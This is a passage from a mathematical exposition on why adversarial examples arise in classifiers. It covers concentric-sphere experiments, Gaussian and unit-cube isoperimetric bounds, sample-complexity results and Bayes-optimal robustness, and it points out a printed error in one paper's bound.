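where μ(E) is the error rate on the inner sphere. For an error rate of 1% and n = 500, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

The curve rightly omits the stray factor of √2 in the proof sketch. Including it would raise the result to 0.15. The curve is inaccurate near an error rate of one half, where it drops to zero even though the average distance to a hemisphere is about 0.4/√n. This makes almost no difference at the small error rates that matter here.

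The comparison covered 60 models, with four random starts for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes, which ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The architectures were the small ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Several times during training, Gilmer and colleagues estimated each model's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to error from 100 attacks. The measured distances were always close to the curve. A few lay slightly above it, which can happen because sampling is noisy and the attack overestimates distances.

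The three architectures are very different but follow the same curve, which is good evidence that the errors in this task do not come from a flaw in one design. However, the plot leaves out the most accurate networks, because it includes only models whose errors are common enough to count, at rates above roughly one in a million.

The first ReLU network is one of those. If its errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, the cap would cover about one point in 35,000, and the sample of 10 million inner points would have contained nearly 300 errors. The sample contained none. At an error rate of one in ten million, the largest possible average distance on the curve is about 0.23. The measured 0.18 is consistent with the theorem, but this network's errors were closer to typical inputs than they had to be. If its true error rate is much lower than one in ten million, the gap between 0.18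 and the largest possible distance is wider.

The same inequality implies that nearly every misclassified point on the sphere is a short distance from a correctly classified one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that an error found by an attacker is the same kind of error as one found by chance, and they see no hope of finding a feature that would distinguish the two on this dataset.

### The classifier that makes no errors

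A simple classifier for this task is both perfect and robust. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, note that the rule with threshold 1.15 withstands every perturbation of up to 0.15 and that no classifier can do better. The spheres may therefore seem an odd choice of evidence that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Some later accounts overstate the result. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, summarise the experiment as showing that adversarial examples exist on the spheres even for an optimal classifier, which the quadratic network's perfect solution contradicts.

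Gilmer and colleagues make the narrower claim that enough data and a suitable model can remove the adversarial examples from this dataset, but only by greatly reducing the error rate. At n = 500 and a perturbation budget of 0.15, which the perfect rule withstands, a classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere has an adversarial risk of at least 85% there. At an error rate of one in ten million, the risk is still at least about 3%. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10 at a 1% error rate, and doubling it requires reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000.

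The reply answers the objection as far as the theorem goes, but it leaves open why networks retain a small error rate on a task with such a simple solution. The geometry of the sphere cannot explain this error, since the same geometry permits a perfect classifier.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning method that comes close to the perfect rule without being told that length matters, using the distances between pairs of points. In high dimension, two random points on the inner sphere are about √2 = 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each sphere about 1.64. The method links every pair of training points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, so the inner points are all linked to one another and the outer points have no links. A new point is linked to all the inner training points if it lies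 on the inner sphere, and to no training points if it lies on the outer sphere.

Eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links turn this pattern into numerical features. These features take one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, except on a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially with n. Perturbations of up to (R − 1)/8 do not change them. For R = 1.3 this is 0.0375, a quarter of the best possible budget. This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, because an exponentially small error region can lie at a fixed distance from most of the sphere. The guarantee needs a higher dimension than the original experiment's, because at n = 500 a little under 1% of pairs on the inner sphere are still farther apart than the threshold.

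The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, fails because of the same distances. A point on the outer sphere is usually closer to inner training points than to outer ones, so the classifier labels it "inner".

Głuch and Urbanke start instead from an accurate classifier f and build a robust one from it. They cut the space at random into cells whose diameter is smaller than the gap between the spheres, so that no cell contains data from both classes. Every point in a cell then receives the label that f gives to most of the data there. For a whole cell to be wrong, f must be wrong on at least half of its data, so the new error rate is at most twice the old one. A perturbation can change the label only if it crosses from one cell to another. With a suitable way of cutting, the chance that a random input is within r of a cell's edge is at most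 a constant times rn, and the adversarial risk of the new classifier is therefore at most

2μ(E) + O(rn),

where E is the error region of f. This keeps the risk low for budgets of order 1/n.

Głuch and Urbanke claim that this is close to the best possible for a classifier with the same error rate, but their calculation appears to be mistaken. They assume that expanding a cap by r multiplies its size by (1 + r)ⁿ. If so, a cap covering 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions would cover half of it after expanding by 0.008, but the correct figure is 0.10. The best possible budget is of order 1/√n, about √n times larger than theirs. They do reach that order in a different setting, where the adversary does not know the random choices used to cut the space.

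The construction is a thought experiment, and Głuch and Urbanke present the spheres as one. One version needs data samples in every relevant cell, and covering a sphere in 500 dimensions takes more than 10²⁵⁰ cells of diameter 0.3. The other version replaces the data in a cell with points spread evenly through it, which requires f to behave as well between the spheres as on them.

### Errors on the opposite sphere

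The attack of Gilmer and colleagues keeps each input on its own sphere. Another attack moves an input to the other sphere, which changes its true label, and succeeds if the classifier's prediction stays the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes a classifier that is vulnerable to this attack even though it reached perfect accuracy on samples from the two spheres. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the classifier measures the length of only some of the coordinates. An adversary can take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen the remaining coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still label it "inner".

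This is an adversarial example under the error-region definition, because the classifier mislabels the new point. It is not one under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because the classifier's label has not changed and was right for the original point. A defence that only makes a classifier's labels more stable can therefore leave such errors in place, or add to them.

Errors of this kind became evidence in a separate dispute about why neural networks work on data they have not seen. Most mathematical guarantees rely on uniform convergence, which means that for nearly every possible training set, all the classifiers a training method might produce have about the same error rate on that set as on new data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) uses two concentric spheres to argue that this approach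 can fail completely.

Their spheres had radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained wide ReLU networks, with 100,000 hidden units, on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points. The error rate on new data was small and fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere, a distance of only 0.1, and labelled it according to the sphere it had moved to. The networks misclassified all of these points.

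Because the data are spread evenly over each sphere, the moved points have exactly the same distribution as a fresh training set. An accurate network can therefore misclassify every point in an ordinary-looking dataset, so a bound that must hold for nearly all datasets at once can guarantee almost nothing. Nagarajan and Kolter report two limits to this failure. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified every point correctly, including the moved ones, and for a network of a given size, the effect weakens when the training set becomes too large.

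Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to a property of ReLU networks. If a network has no bias terms (constants added to the inputs of its units), multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number and leaves its sign unchanged. The network therefore gives the same label to a training point and to its rescaled copy on the other sphere, so if it classifies the training point correctly, it gets the copy wrong. Only the bias terms let the network use length, the one feature that matters in this task.

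Bachmann and colleagues studied networks with infinitely many units per layer, for which training has an exact solution, and with a bias only in the output layer. They proved that when the two classes are equally common, the accuracy on the moved points can only be 0, one half or 1. The value depends on a single number that grows with the output bias and, on average, with the size of the training set. For radii 1 and 1.11, the accuracy jumps to one half when this number passes about 9.1 and to 1 when it passes about 10.1. With an outer radius of 2, the thresholds drop to 1 and 2, which fits the observation that the effect disappears at that radius. In experiments, a larger initial output bias also removed the effect from a network of ordinary width.

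They conclude that the failure reflects an unusual dataset rather than a deeper problem with neural networks. Their case is strong for the spheres, but it does not settle the wider dispute, because Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence fails for a simple linear classifier on quite different data. The case for an unusual dataset also bears on the original experiment. On the spheres, a point's class depends only on its length, not its direction, which is awkward for ReLU networks and unlikely in images. Some of the difficulty networks have with this task may therefore be peculiar to it.

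### From spheres to handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a version of their theorem on real data, but their results on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, were discouraging. A sphere varies equally in all directions, so all caps of the same measure are equivalent. The MNIST images vary a great deal along about 100 directions and very little along the rest, so an error region can stay much farther from most images if it lies at the far end of a direction with high variance.

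They took the direction of greatest variance and chose a half-space perpendicular to it that contained 1% of the training images. This half-space also contained 1% of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to it was 6.59. A half-space along a direction of low variance contained only 0.01% of the images but had an average distance of 0.084. Therefore, any upper bound on the average distance that depends only on the error rate must be at least 6.59 for an error rate of 1% on MNIST.

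| Set of MNIST images | Measure | Average distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of a standard convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Half-space, direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The standard network's errors are about five times closer to typical images than the first half-space is, so geometry alone does not force them to be that close. The adversarially trained network, which was trained on attacked images, made twice as many errors as the standard one, yet its errors were almost four times as far away. This reverses the pattern on the spheres, where the measured distance closely followed the error rate and shrank as errors increased. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance for the adversarially trained network to be somewhat below 5.0, because attacks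 overestimate it. They also stressed that the half-space is an artificial set that no trained network has as its error region. A theorem restricted to the error regions that training produces could give a stronger bound, but they did not have one.

Later authors have been similarly cautious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere bound as a statement about concentration of measure and says that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the role of dimension by shrinking photographs to various sizes and attacking classifiers trained at each size. Attacks became easier as the number of pixels grew, which matches the result on the spheres. But the classes also became more tightly localised, and so less like the evenly spread data that the theorems assume. The researchers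 leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

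## Gaussian data: an exact bound that a flat boundary attains

We write N(0, σ²I) for the distribution of an input whose n coordinates are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the sphere, the normal distribution gave only an approximate formula for the growth of a cap. For Gaussian data, the corresponding formula is exact in every dimension. Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975) proved that, for L2 perturbations, every error region E satisfies

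μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r/σ).

Half-spaces attain this bound. The half-space of points whose first coordinate is below a has probability Φ(a/σ). Expanding it by r moves its edge to a + r and raises its probability to Φ((a + r)/σ), which equals the right-hand side of the inequality.

For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) is −2.33. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. These distances don't depend on the dimension, but the typical length of an input does. The squares of the n coordinates add up to about nσ², so a typical input has length about σ√n. In three dimensions that is 1.7σ, which is less than both distances. For n = 3,072 it is 55.4σ, and the two distances are 4.2% and 8.4% of it.

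### From the sphere, and from coin flips

These percentages are the same as on the sphere because of a limit usually credited to Poincaré. For a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius σ√N in N dimensions, the distribution of the first n coordinates tends to N(0, σ²I) as N grows and n stays fixed.

Lévy's inequality then carries over to Gaussian space. Given a set A in n dimensions, let A′ be the set of points on the large sphere whose first n coordinates form a point of A. The share of the sphere that A′ covers tends to μ(A). Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so any point within r of A′ projects to a point within r of A. In the limit, μ(A_r) is therefore at least the share of the sphere that the r-expansion of A′ covers. By Lévy's inequality, that share is at least what a cap of the same measure as A′ would cover after the same expansion. As N grows, the cap's edge flattens,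 and the first n coordinates of its points fill a half-space.

Sergey Bobkov found a proof in 1997 that does not use the sphere. It starts from the function I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. For σ = 1, this is the rate at which a half-space of probability p gains probability as it begins to expand. Bobkov showed that any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 satisfy

I((a + b)/2) ≤ ½√(I(a)² + (a − b)²/4) + ½√(I(b)² + (a − b)²/4).

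This is a statement about a single coin flip, where a and b are the values of a function on heads and tails. Induction extends it to functions of many flips, which are functions on the discrete cube. Suitably scaled sums of flips approach a normal distribution by the central limit theorem, so the inequality carries over to Gaussian space, where it implies the isoperimetric inequality.

### Noisy copies of one photograph

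Photographs are not Gaussian, but the noisy copies of a single photograph are, if the noise is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply the exact inequality to real image classifiers. They assumed that the noise never changes the true label. If a classifier errs on a share μ(E) < ½ of the noisy copies, the inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

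−σΦ⁻¹(μ(E)).

They tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they attacked 1,000 noisy copies and took the median distance to the errors the attacks found. These distances were close to the largest the inequality allows. Adversarial training moved the errors of a CIFAR-10 network farther away, but mainly because it reduced the network's error rate in noise. The attacks may have missed nearer errors, so the true distances could be further below the limit.

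The theorem does not cover the clean photograph at the centre of the noise. Suppose n = 3,072, σ = 0.1, and the errors fill everything outside a ball around the photograph that contains 99% of the noisy copies. The photograph is then about 5.7 from the nearest error, although the median noisy copy is 0.16 away. If the errors instead fill a half-space with the same 1% probability, the photograph is 0.23 from the nearest error, while the noise typically moves it by 5.5. Ford and colleagues found that, for most clean test images, the trained networks' nearest errors lay at roughly the distance predicted for a half-space, which the inequality alone does not imply.

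Eliminating a network's errors on noisy images is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

### Unequal variances

Suppose now that coordinate i has its own standard deviation σᵢ, and let σ_max be the largest of them. (If the coordinates are correlated, a rotation of the axes reduces the problem to this case.) We can write the input as x = (σ₁z₁, …, σₙzₙ), where the zᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. Moving z by a distance s moves x by at most σ_max·s, so an adversary who can move x by r can produce any change in z of length up to r/σ_max. The inequality for z then gives

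μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r/σ_max).

The same argument works for other maps that stretch distances by a bounded factor, including one from Gaussian space to the unit cube. Inequalities about how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another extend the result further.

A half-space perpendicular to the direction of largest variance attains the bound. Directions of small variance give no protection. Shrinking them while σ_max stays the same leaves the bound unchanged but makes typical inputs shorter, so the guaranteed budget becomes a larger fraction of their length. Errors at the far end of a narrow direction are easier to reach. At a 1% error rate, half of all inputs are within 2.33 times that direction's standard deviation of an error.

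A few directions of large variance weaken the bound considerably. If all 3,072 coordinates have standard deviation 1, the perturbation size needed for 50% adversarial risk at a 1% error rate is at most 2.33, or 4.2% of the typical input length. If one coordinate has standard deviation 20, this limit rises to 46.5, while the typical length rises only from 55.4 to 58.9. A classifier that errs only on the 1% of inputs with the largest values of that coordinate keeps its errors at least 46.5, or 79% of the typical length, away from half of all inputs.

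In general, the relevant dimension is not the number of coordinates but

k = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)/σ_max²,

and the budget for 50% risk at a 1% error rate is at most 2.33/√k of the typical length. In the example, k is less than 9. The MNIST half-spaces of Gilmer and colleagues show the same effect, since the distant one lay along the direction of greatest variance.

### Changed predictions

Fawzi and colleagues used the Gaussian inequality to bound the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Their result for Gaussian inputs with σ = 1 is as follows. Let pᵢ be the probability of the region that receives label i, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). The probability that a perturbation of length at most r can change the classifier's label is at least

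Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + r) − Φ(aᵢ)].

For each label i, the proof expands the region that receives any other label, which has probability 1 − pᵢ, and counts what the expansion adds. If no label covers more than half the space, the sum is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−r²/2),

which is 83% at r = 2. For two labels separated by a hyperplane through the origin, the sum is exact and gives 95%.

Like the other bounds on changed predictions, this one holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) object in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the bound applies equally to human vision, so it does not distinguish human vision from current classifiers, even though people still recognise many of the images that fool classifiers.

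Fawzi and colleagues also bounded the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. For equally common labels, their upper bound falls from 0.80 with two labels to 0.47 with ten and 0.28 with a thousand. The shape of the regions can matter far more than the number of labels. If two labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard with unit cells in 100 dimensions, a perturbation of 0.1 can change the label of more than 99.99% of inputs, compared with 8% for a single flat boundary through the origin.

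A further theorem concerns attacks that transfer from one classifier to another. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and no label of the first covers more than ½ − δ of the space. Then, with probability at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−r²/2) − 2δ,

a single perturbation of length at most r changes both classifiers' predictions. For δ = 1% and r = 3, this is about 97%. The proof expands the set of points to which neither classifier gives label i. That set still covers at least half the space, so a short move reaches it from almost everywhere.

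### Two Gaussian classes

A single Gaussian distribution doesn't model how the classes differ. The simplest model that does has two equally common classes, with distributions N(θ, σ²I) and N(−θ, σ²I). These distributions overlap, so an input no longer determines its class with certainty. Success is therefore judged by the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the perturbed input to a different class from the one the original input was drawn from.

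The most accurate classifier checks the sign of θ·x, so its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two means. Each mean is at distance ‖θ‖ from the boundary, and the error rate is

Φ(−‖θ‖/σ).

An adversary with budget r can push any correctly classified point within distance r of the boundary across it, so the adversarial risk is Φ((r − ‖θ‖)/σ). This equals the lower bound that the Gaussian inequality gives when applied to each class separately, so no classifier with the same error rate on each class has a lower adversarial risk at any budget.

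Whether this minimum is alarming depends on how far apart the classes are. The table gives four cases for n = 3,072.

| ‖θ‖ | Error rate | Budget for 50% risk | Budget as share of typical input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33σ | 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| 5σ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5σ | 9% |
| 10σ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10σ | 18% |
| σ√n = 55.4σ | about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | 55.4σ | 71% |

In the top row, a perturbation of 4.65σ raises the risk to 99%, but that is also the distance between the means, so the perturbation can move one class exactly onto the other. In the bottom row, ‖θ‖ grows like √n, so the error rate falls exponentially with the dimension and the classifier withstands perturbations comparable to the length of the input. This is consistent with concentration, as it was on the concentric spheres, because the error region is exponentially small.

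### A robust classifier that is hard to learn

A good classifier can be hard to find even when one exists. Schmidt and colleagues used the mixture to compare how many examples a learner needs for ordinary accuracy and for robustness. They measured perturbations in L-infinity, set ‖θ‖ = √n, and let σ be as large as a small constant times n^(1/4).

For example, let n = 10,000, σ = 5, and let every entry of θ be 1 or −1. A classifier that uses θ has an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Given only one labelled example x, a learner can use x in place of θ, reversing its sign if it came from the negative class. Because x is a noisy copy of θ, the means are then about 19.6 from the boundary instead of 100, and the error rate is about 1 in 23,000.

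The learned boundary is also flat, so it lies on the Gaussian bound. Its L2 distances are shorter by exactly the amount its higher error rate implies. In L-infinity, an adversary can fool the learned classifier on half of all inputs by changing every coordinate by about 0.25, whereas fooling the best classifier as often takes changes of almost 1. Both changes are small compared with the noise in each coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 5.

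Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for an ordinary error rate of 1%. For an L-infinity budget r up to ¼, order r²√n examples are enough to keep the adversarial risk at 1%. When σ is of order n^(1/4), any learning algorithm given fewer than order r²√n/log n examples has an expected adversarial risk close to one half, about the same as a classifier that gives every input the same label. For a fixed budget, robustness therefore requires about √n times as many examples as accuracy, up to a logarithmic factor.

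The proof of the lower bound draws θ at random from N(0, I). After m examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is z, and the remaining uncertainty is the same in every direction. Given these examples, new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussians centred at z and −z. The adversary uses one perturbation per class, subtracting z from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution given the examples, so no learning algorithm can produce a rule that separates them. The entries of z have standard deviation √(m/(σ² + m)), so when m is much smaller than σ², every entry is small and the shift is within the adversary's limit.

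This limit arises because the learner lacks information about θ, whereas the isoperimetric bound applies even to a learner with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of such a data shortage on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 87% without an attack and only 47% with one.

### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

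The boundary between two equal round Gaussians is both the most accurate and the most robust. For other shapes, the most accurate boundary may not be the most robust. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, studied the Bayes-optimal classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the higher density there. When the classes are equally common, no rule is more accurate. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction.

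They proved that if two round Gaussians of equal variance are far apart relative to σ, almost every point withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the means. A second theorem covers classes that lie close to low-dimensional flat patches, as image data may. If the classes vary equally along their patches and have the same small amount of noise around them, almost every point withstands perturbations of up to half the smallest distance between patches of different classes. Neither theorem involves the dimension n.

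The result changes when one class is very thin in a direction where the other is not. As the thin class's variance in that direction tends to zero, almost all of its points come arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. This can happen even in one dimension, for example when the first class has distribution N(0, 0.01²) and the second N(0, 1). The densities are equal at about ±0.030, so the optimal classifier assigns everything between these two points to the first class. It misclassifies 1.3% of inputs, and every point of the first class that it classifies correctly is within 0.030 of the boundary. Adding any number of coordinates with the same distribution in both classes does not change the error rate or these distances.

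These changed predictions are not mistakes by the classifier's own standard, because an input beyond the boundary is more likely to belong to the second class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise defines adversarial examples by the true label, and states that a Bayes classifier has none if the data fill the whole domain.

A robust classifier can exist even when the most accurate one is fragile. In the one-dimensional example, moving the boundary from ±0.030 to ±0.060 raises the error rate from 1.3% to 2.4%, but at a budget of 0.03 it cuts the adversarial risk under the corrupted-instance definition from 51% to 3.7%. This shift is very small compared with the width of the second class. In many of the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the classifiers that minimise adversarial risk also have boundaries near the ordinary optimal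 one.

To see which case applies to neural networks, Richardson and Weiss built image datasets with known distributions. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class of face photographs and handwritten digits, then drew new images from the mixtures. The images in the 12 face datasets and three digit datasets looked realistic but somewhat blurred. In the symmetric versions, every component had the same small noise. The asymmetric versions also gave each class one component with much larger noise.

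On the asymmetric male/female dataset, attacks on the optimal classifier needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.9, which is almost invisible. On the symmetric version they needed 3.3, which visibly changed the faces. The researchers then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the symmetric data. In all 15 cases the networks were accurate but easy to attack. For smiling and non-smiling faces, the average perturbation needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal classifier.

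A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes, reached 2.23 on the same training data when its boundary could curve, but only 0.58 when the boundary had to be flat. A flat boundary is best for a single Gaussian cloud, but these classes consist of many clouds, and the optimal boundary between them is curved.

Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability, and that the networks' fragility on the symmetric data is a failure of training. The optimal classifier supports this conclusion because it is both accurate and robust on those data. Training on up to a million images did not make the networks noticeably more robust. This is consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which gives a number of examples that robust learning requires but does not give one that guarantees success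 for every training method. The evidence from real photographs is less clear, because the optimal classifier for them is unknown. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the curved support vector machine was again harder to attack than the network, but its accuracy was on average 7% lower.

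## Images as points of the unit cube

A pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum, whereas a Gaussian coordinate can take any value. If black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the images with n coordinates are exactly the points of the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ. For this reason Shafahi and colleagues treat the cube as a more realistic setting than the sphere. The simplest distribution on the cube is the uniform one, under which μ(A) is the volume of A, written vol(A). The coordinates are then independent, so a typical sample looks like the static on an untuned television.

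For n = 3,072, the longest diagonal of the cube has length √n = 55.4, and two random points are typically √(n/6) = 22.6 apart in L2. These distances provide a scale for judging whether the budgets below are small or large.

### Why no single shape is best

On the sphere, caps expand least at every size and for every budget. In Gaussian space, half-spaces do. The cube has no such family of shapes. In the square, for example, an error region of area a could be a strip along one side or a quarter-disc in a corner. Only the part of its boundary inside the square matters, because the region can't expand past the sides. That part has length 1 for the strip and √(πa) for the quarter-disc. For very small budgets, the quarter-disc therefore expands less if a is below 1/π, or about 32%, and the strip expands less if a is between 1/π and one half.

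Which shape grows less also depends on the budget r. A quarter-disc that covers 30% of the square grows to 31.97% at r = 0.02, slightly less than the strip's 32%. At r = 0.1 the quarter-disc grows to 40.5%, more than the strip's 40%.

In higher dimensions, the best shapes are known only in special cases, even for very small budgets. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) reviews these cases. For the three-dimensional cube, the conjectured shapes are pieces of balls at the corners, pieces of cylinders along the edges, and slabs parallel to a face. In every dimension, balls centred at the corners are best for small enough volumes, but the volume below which this holds falls to zero as n grows. Hadwiger proved in 1972 that a slab is best when the volume is one half.

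Glaudo extended this to volumes close to one half, but the range he obtained could shrink as the dimension grows. *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube* (Yu, 2026) shows that, in every dimension, slabs are the only best shapes for volumes within 6.25 × 10⁻¹² of one half. An error region with a volume of 1% is far outside that range, and the best shape for that volume in high dimension is unknown.

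Slabs also lose their advantage at larger budgets. The slab of points whose first coordinate is at most ½ expands to volume ½ + r. For large n, the "diagonal half" of points whose coordinates average at most ½ expands to volume close to Φ(√12·r), because the sum of the coordinates has variance n/12 and a move of length r can change it by r√n. At r = 0.1 the expanded slab is smaller, covering 60% of the cube compared with 64% for the expanded diagonal half, but at r = 0.5 it covers the whole cube while the expanded diagonal half covers only 96%.

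### From Gaussian space to the cube

We can bound the expansion from below without finding the shape that expands least, by transferring the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the cube one coordinate at a time.

If z is a standard normal number, then Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, because Φ(z) is below u exactly when z is below Φ⁻¹(u), and this has probability u. The map

T(z) = (Φ(z₁), …, Φ(zₙ))

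therefore turns a standard Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is the normal density, which never exceeds its value at zero, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40. So T shortens every L2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.51.

Take any region A of the cube, and let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that T sends into A. The Gaussian probability of B equals vol(A). A vector within √(2π)·r of B lands within r of A, so vol(A_r) is at least the probability of the expansion of B by √(2π)·r. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

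vol(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·r).

*Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (2023) gives an equivalent derivation that first shrinks the Gaussian by a factor of √(2π) so that the map to the cube has slope at most 1.

If a classifier errs on 1% of the cube, at least half of all points are within 0.93 of an error and at least 99% are within 1.86. These distances do not depend on the dimension n. For n = 3,072, they are about 4% and 8% of the typical distance between two random points. A perturbation of length 0.93 spread equally over all 3,072 coordinates changes each one by 0.017, or about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

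As on the sphere, the inequality also limits the distance between classes. Two classes that each fill 1% of the cube cannot be more than 1.86 apart.

For very small budgets, the bound is exact at volume one half, where it matches the slab. Glaudo proved that it is too low at every other volume between 0 and 1, by a margin that does not vanish as n grows. This surprised him, because the corresponding margin on the sphere does vanish. At larger budgets, the bound is loose even for halves of the cube. At r = 0.5, it guarantees 89.5%, compared with 96% for the diagonal half.

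### Other distances, and a correction

The L_p distance between two points is the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p. For p of 2 or more, it is never larger than the L2 distance, so the L2 bound carries over unchanged. For p below 2, it can be larger by a factor of up to n^(1/p − 1/2). Lemma 3 of Shafahi and colleagues covers both cases by setting p* = min(p, 2):

vol(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·n^(1/2 − 1/p*)·r).

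When n = 3,072, if an error region fills 1% of the cube, at least half of the cube is within L1 distance 51 of it and at least 99% is within 103. By comparison, two random points are typically 1,024 apart. The bound is weak for L-infinity because the perturbation budgets of interest are well below 1.

Shafahi and colleagues then replace Φ by a simpler expression, and here the paper contains an error. Its equations 3 to 5 print exp(−2πr²) where exp(−πr²) is correct. The correct form follows from a bound on the normal tail that Yu proves in one line. For t > 0,

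1 − Φ(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ φ(s) ds ≤ ∫ₜ^∞ (s/t)·φ(s) ds = φ(t)/t = exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)).

If A fills at least half the cube, then t = √(2π)·r, so t²/2 is πr² and

1 − vol(A_r) ≤ exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

For p below 2, the r on the right-hand side becomes n^(1/2 − 1/p)·r. The mistake originates in the paper's appendix, which quotes a tail inequality for exp(−t²) instead of exp(−t²/2). The introduction and Theorem 4 have the right exponent. The text that Shafahi and colleagues submitted for conference review also has the right exponent, but its formula is missing the factor r in the denominator.

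The printed formula is false as well as unproved. For n = 3,072 and r = 1.5, the expansion of the diagonal half misses about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube, which exceeds the printed formula's upper bound of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. The corrected formula gives a bound of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. At r = 1, the correction raises the bound on the missed share from 0.03% to 0.69%.

### Most images of a class

Theorem 2 applies this bound to classes of data, by the same argument as on the sphere. The density bound U_c is the cube's counterpart of V_c: the highest density of class c relative to the uniform distribution. If the label c covers at most half the cube, then, with the exponent corrected, a random image of class c is either misclassified or within L2 distance r of an image with a different label, with probability at least

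1 − U_c·exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

The guarantee is stronger if the label covers much less than half the cube. For a label that covers a share f_c of the cube, one can replace the fraction with 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f_c) + √(2π)·r). With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, at least one label covers no more than 0.1% of the cube. If a class is spread evenly over exactly that 0.1%, its density bound is 1,000. The version for half the cube guarantees nothing for this class until r is above 1.2, but the sharper version guarantees 58% at r = 0.1 and 99% at r = 0.5.

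As on the sphere, the theorem holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

### What the density bound measures

U_c equals 1 only if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. A class with density bound U_c must occupy at least 1/U_c of the volume, so two classes that do not overlap cannot both have a density bound below 2. If ten classes do not overlap, at least one has a density bound of 10 or more.

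Theorem 2 guarantees nothing once U_c reaches 2πr·exp(πr²). This threshold is 145 for r = 1, 3.6 million for r = 2 and 3.6 × 10¹³ for r = 3. It is about 10¹³⁸ for r = 10, the L2 budget that Shafahi and colleagues use to illustrate attacks on photographs.

In 3,072 dimensions, mild restrictions on the pixels are enough to exceed these thresholds. If every coordinate of a class is uniform between 0 and 0.99, then U_c is 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or 2.6 × 10¹³, and the guarantee is vacuous until r is almost 3.

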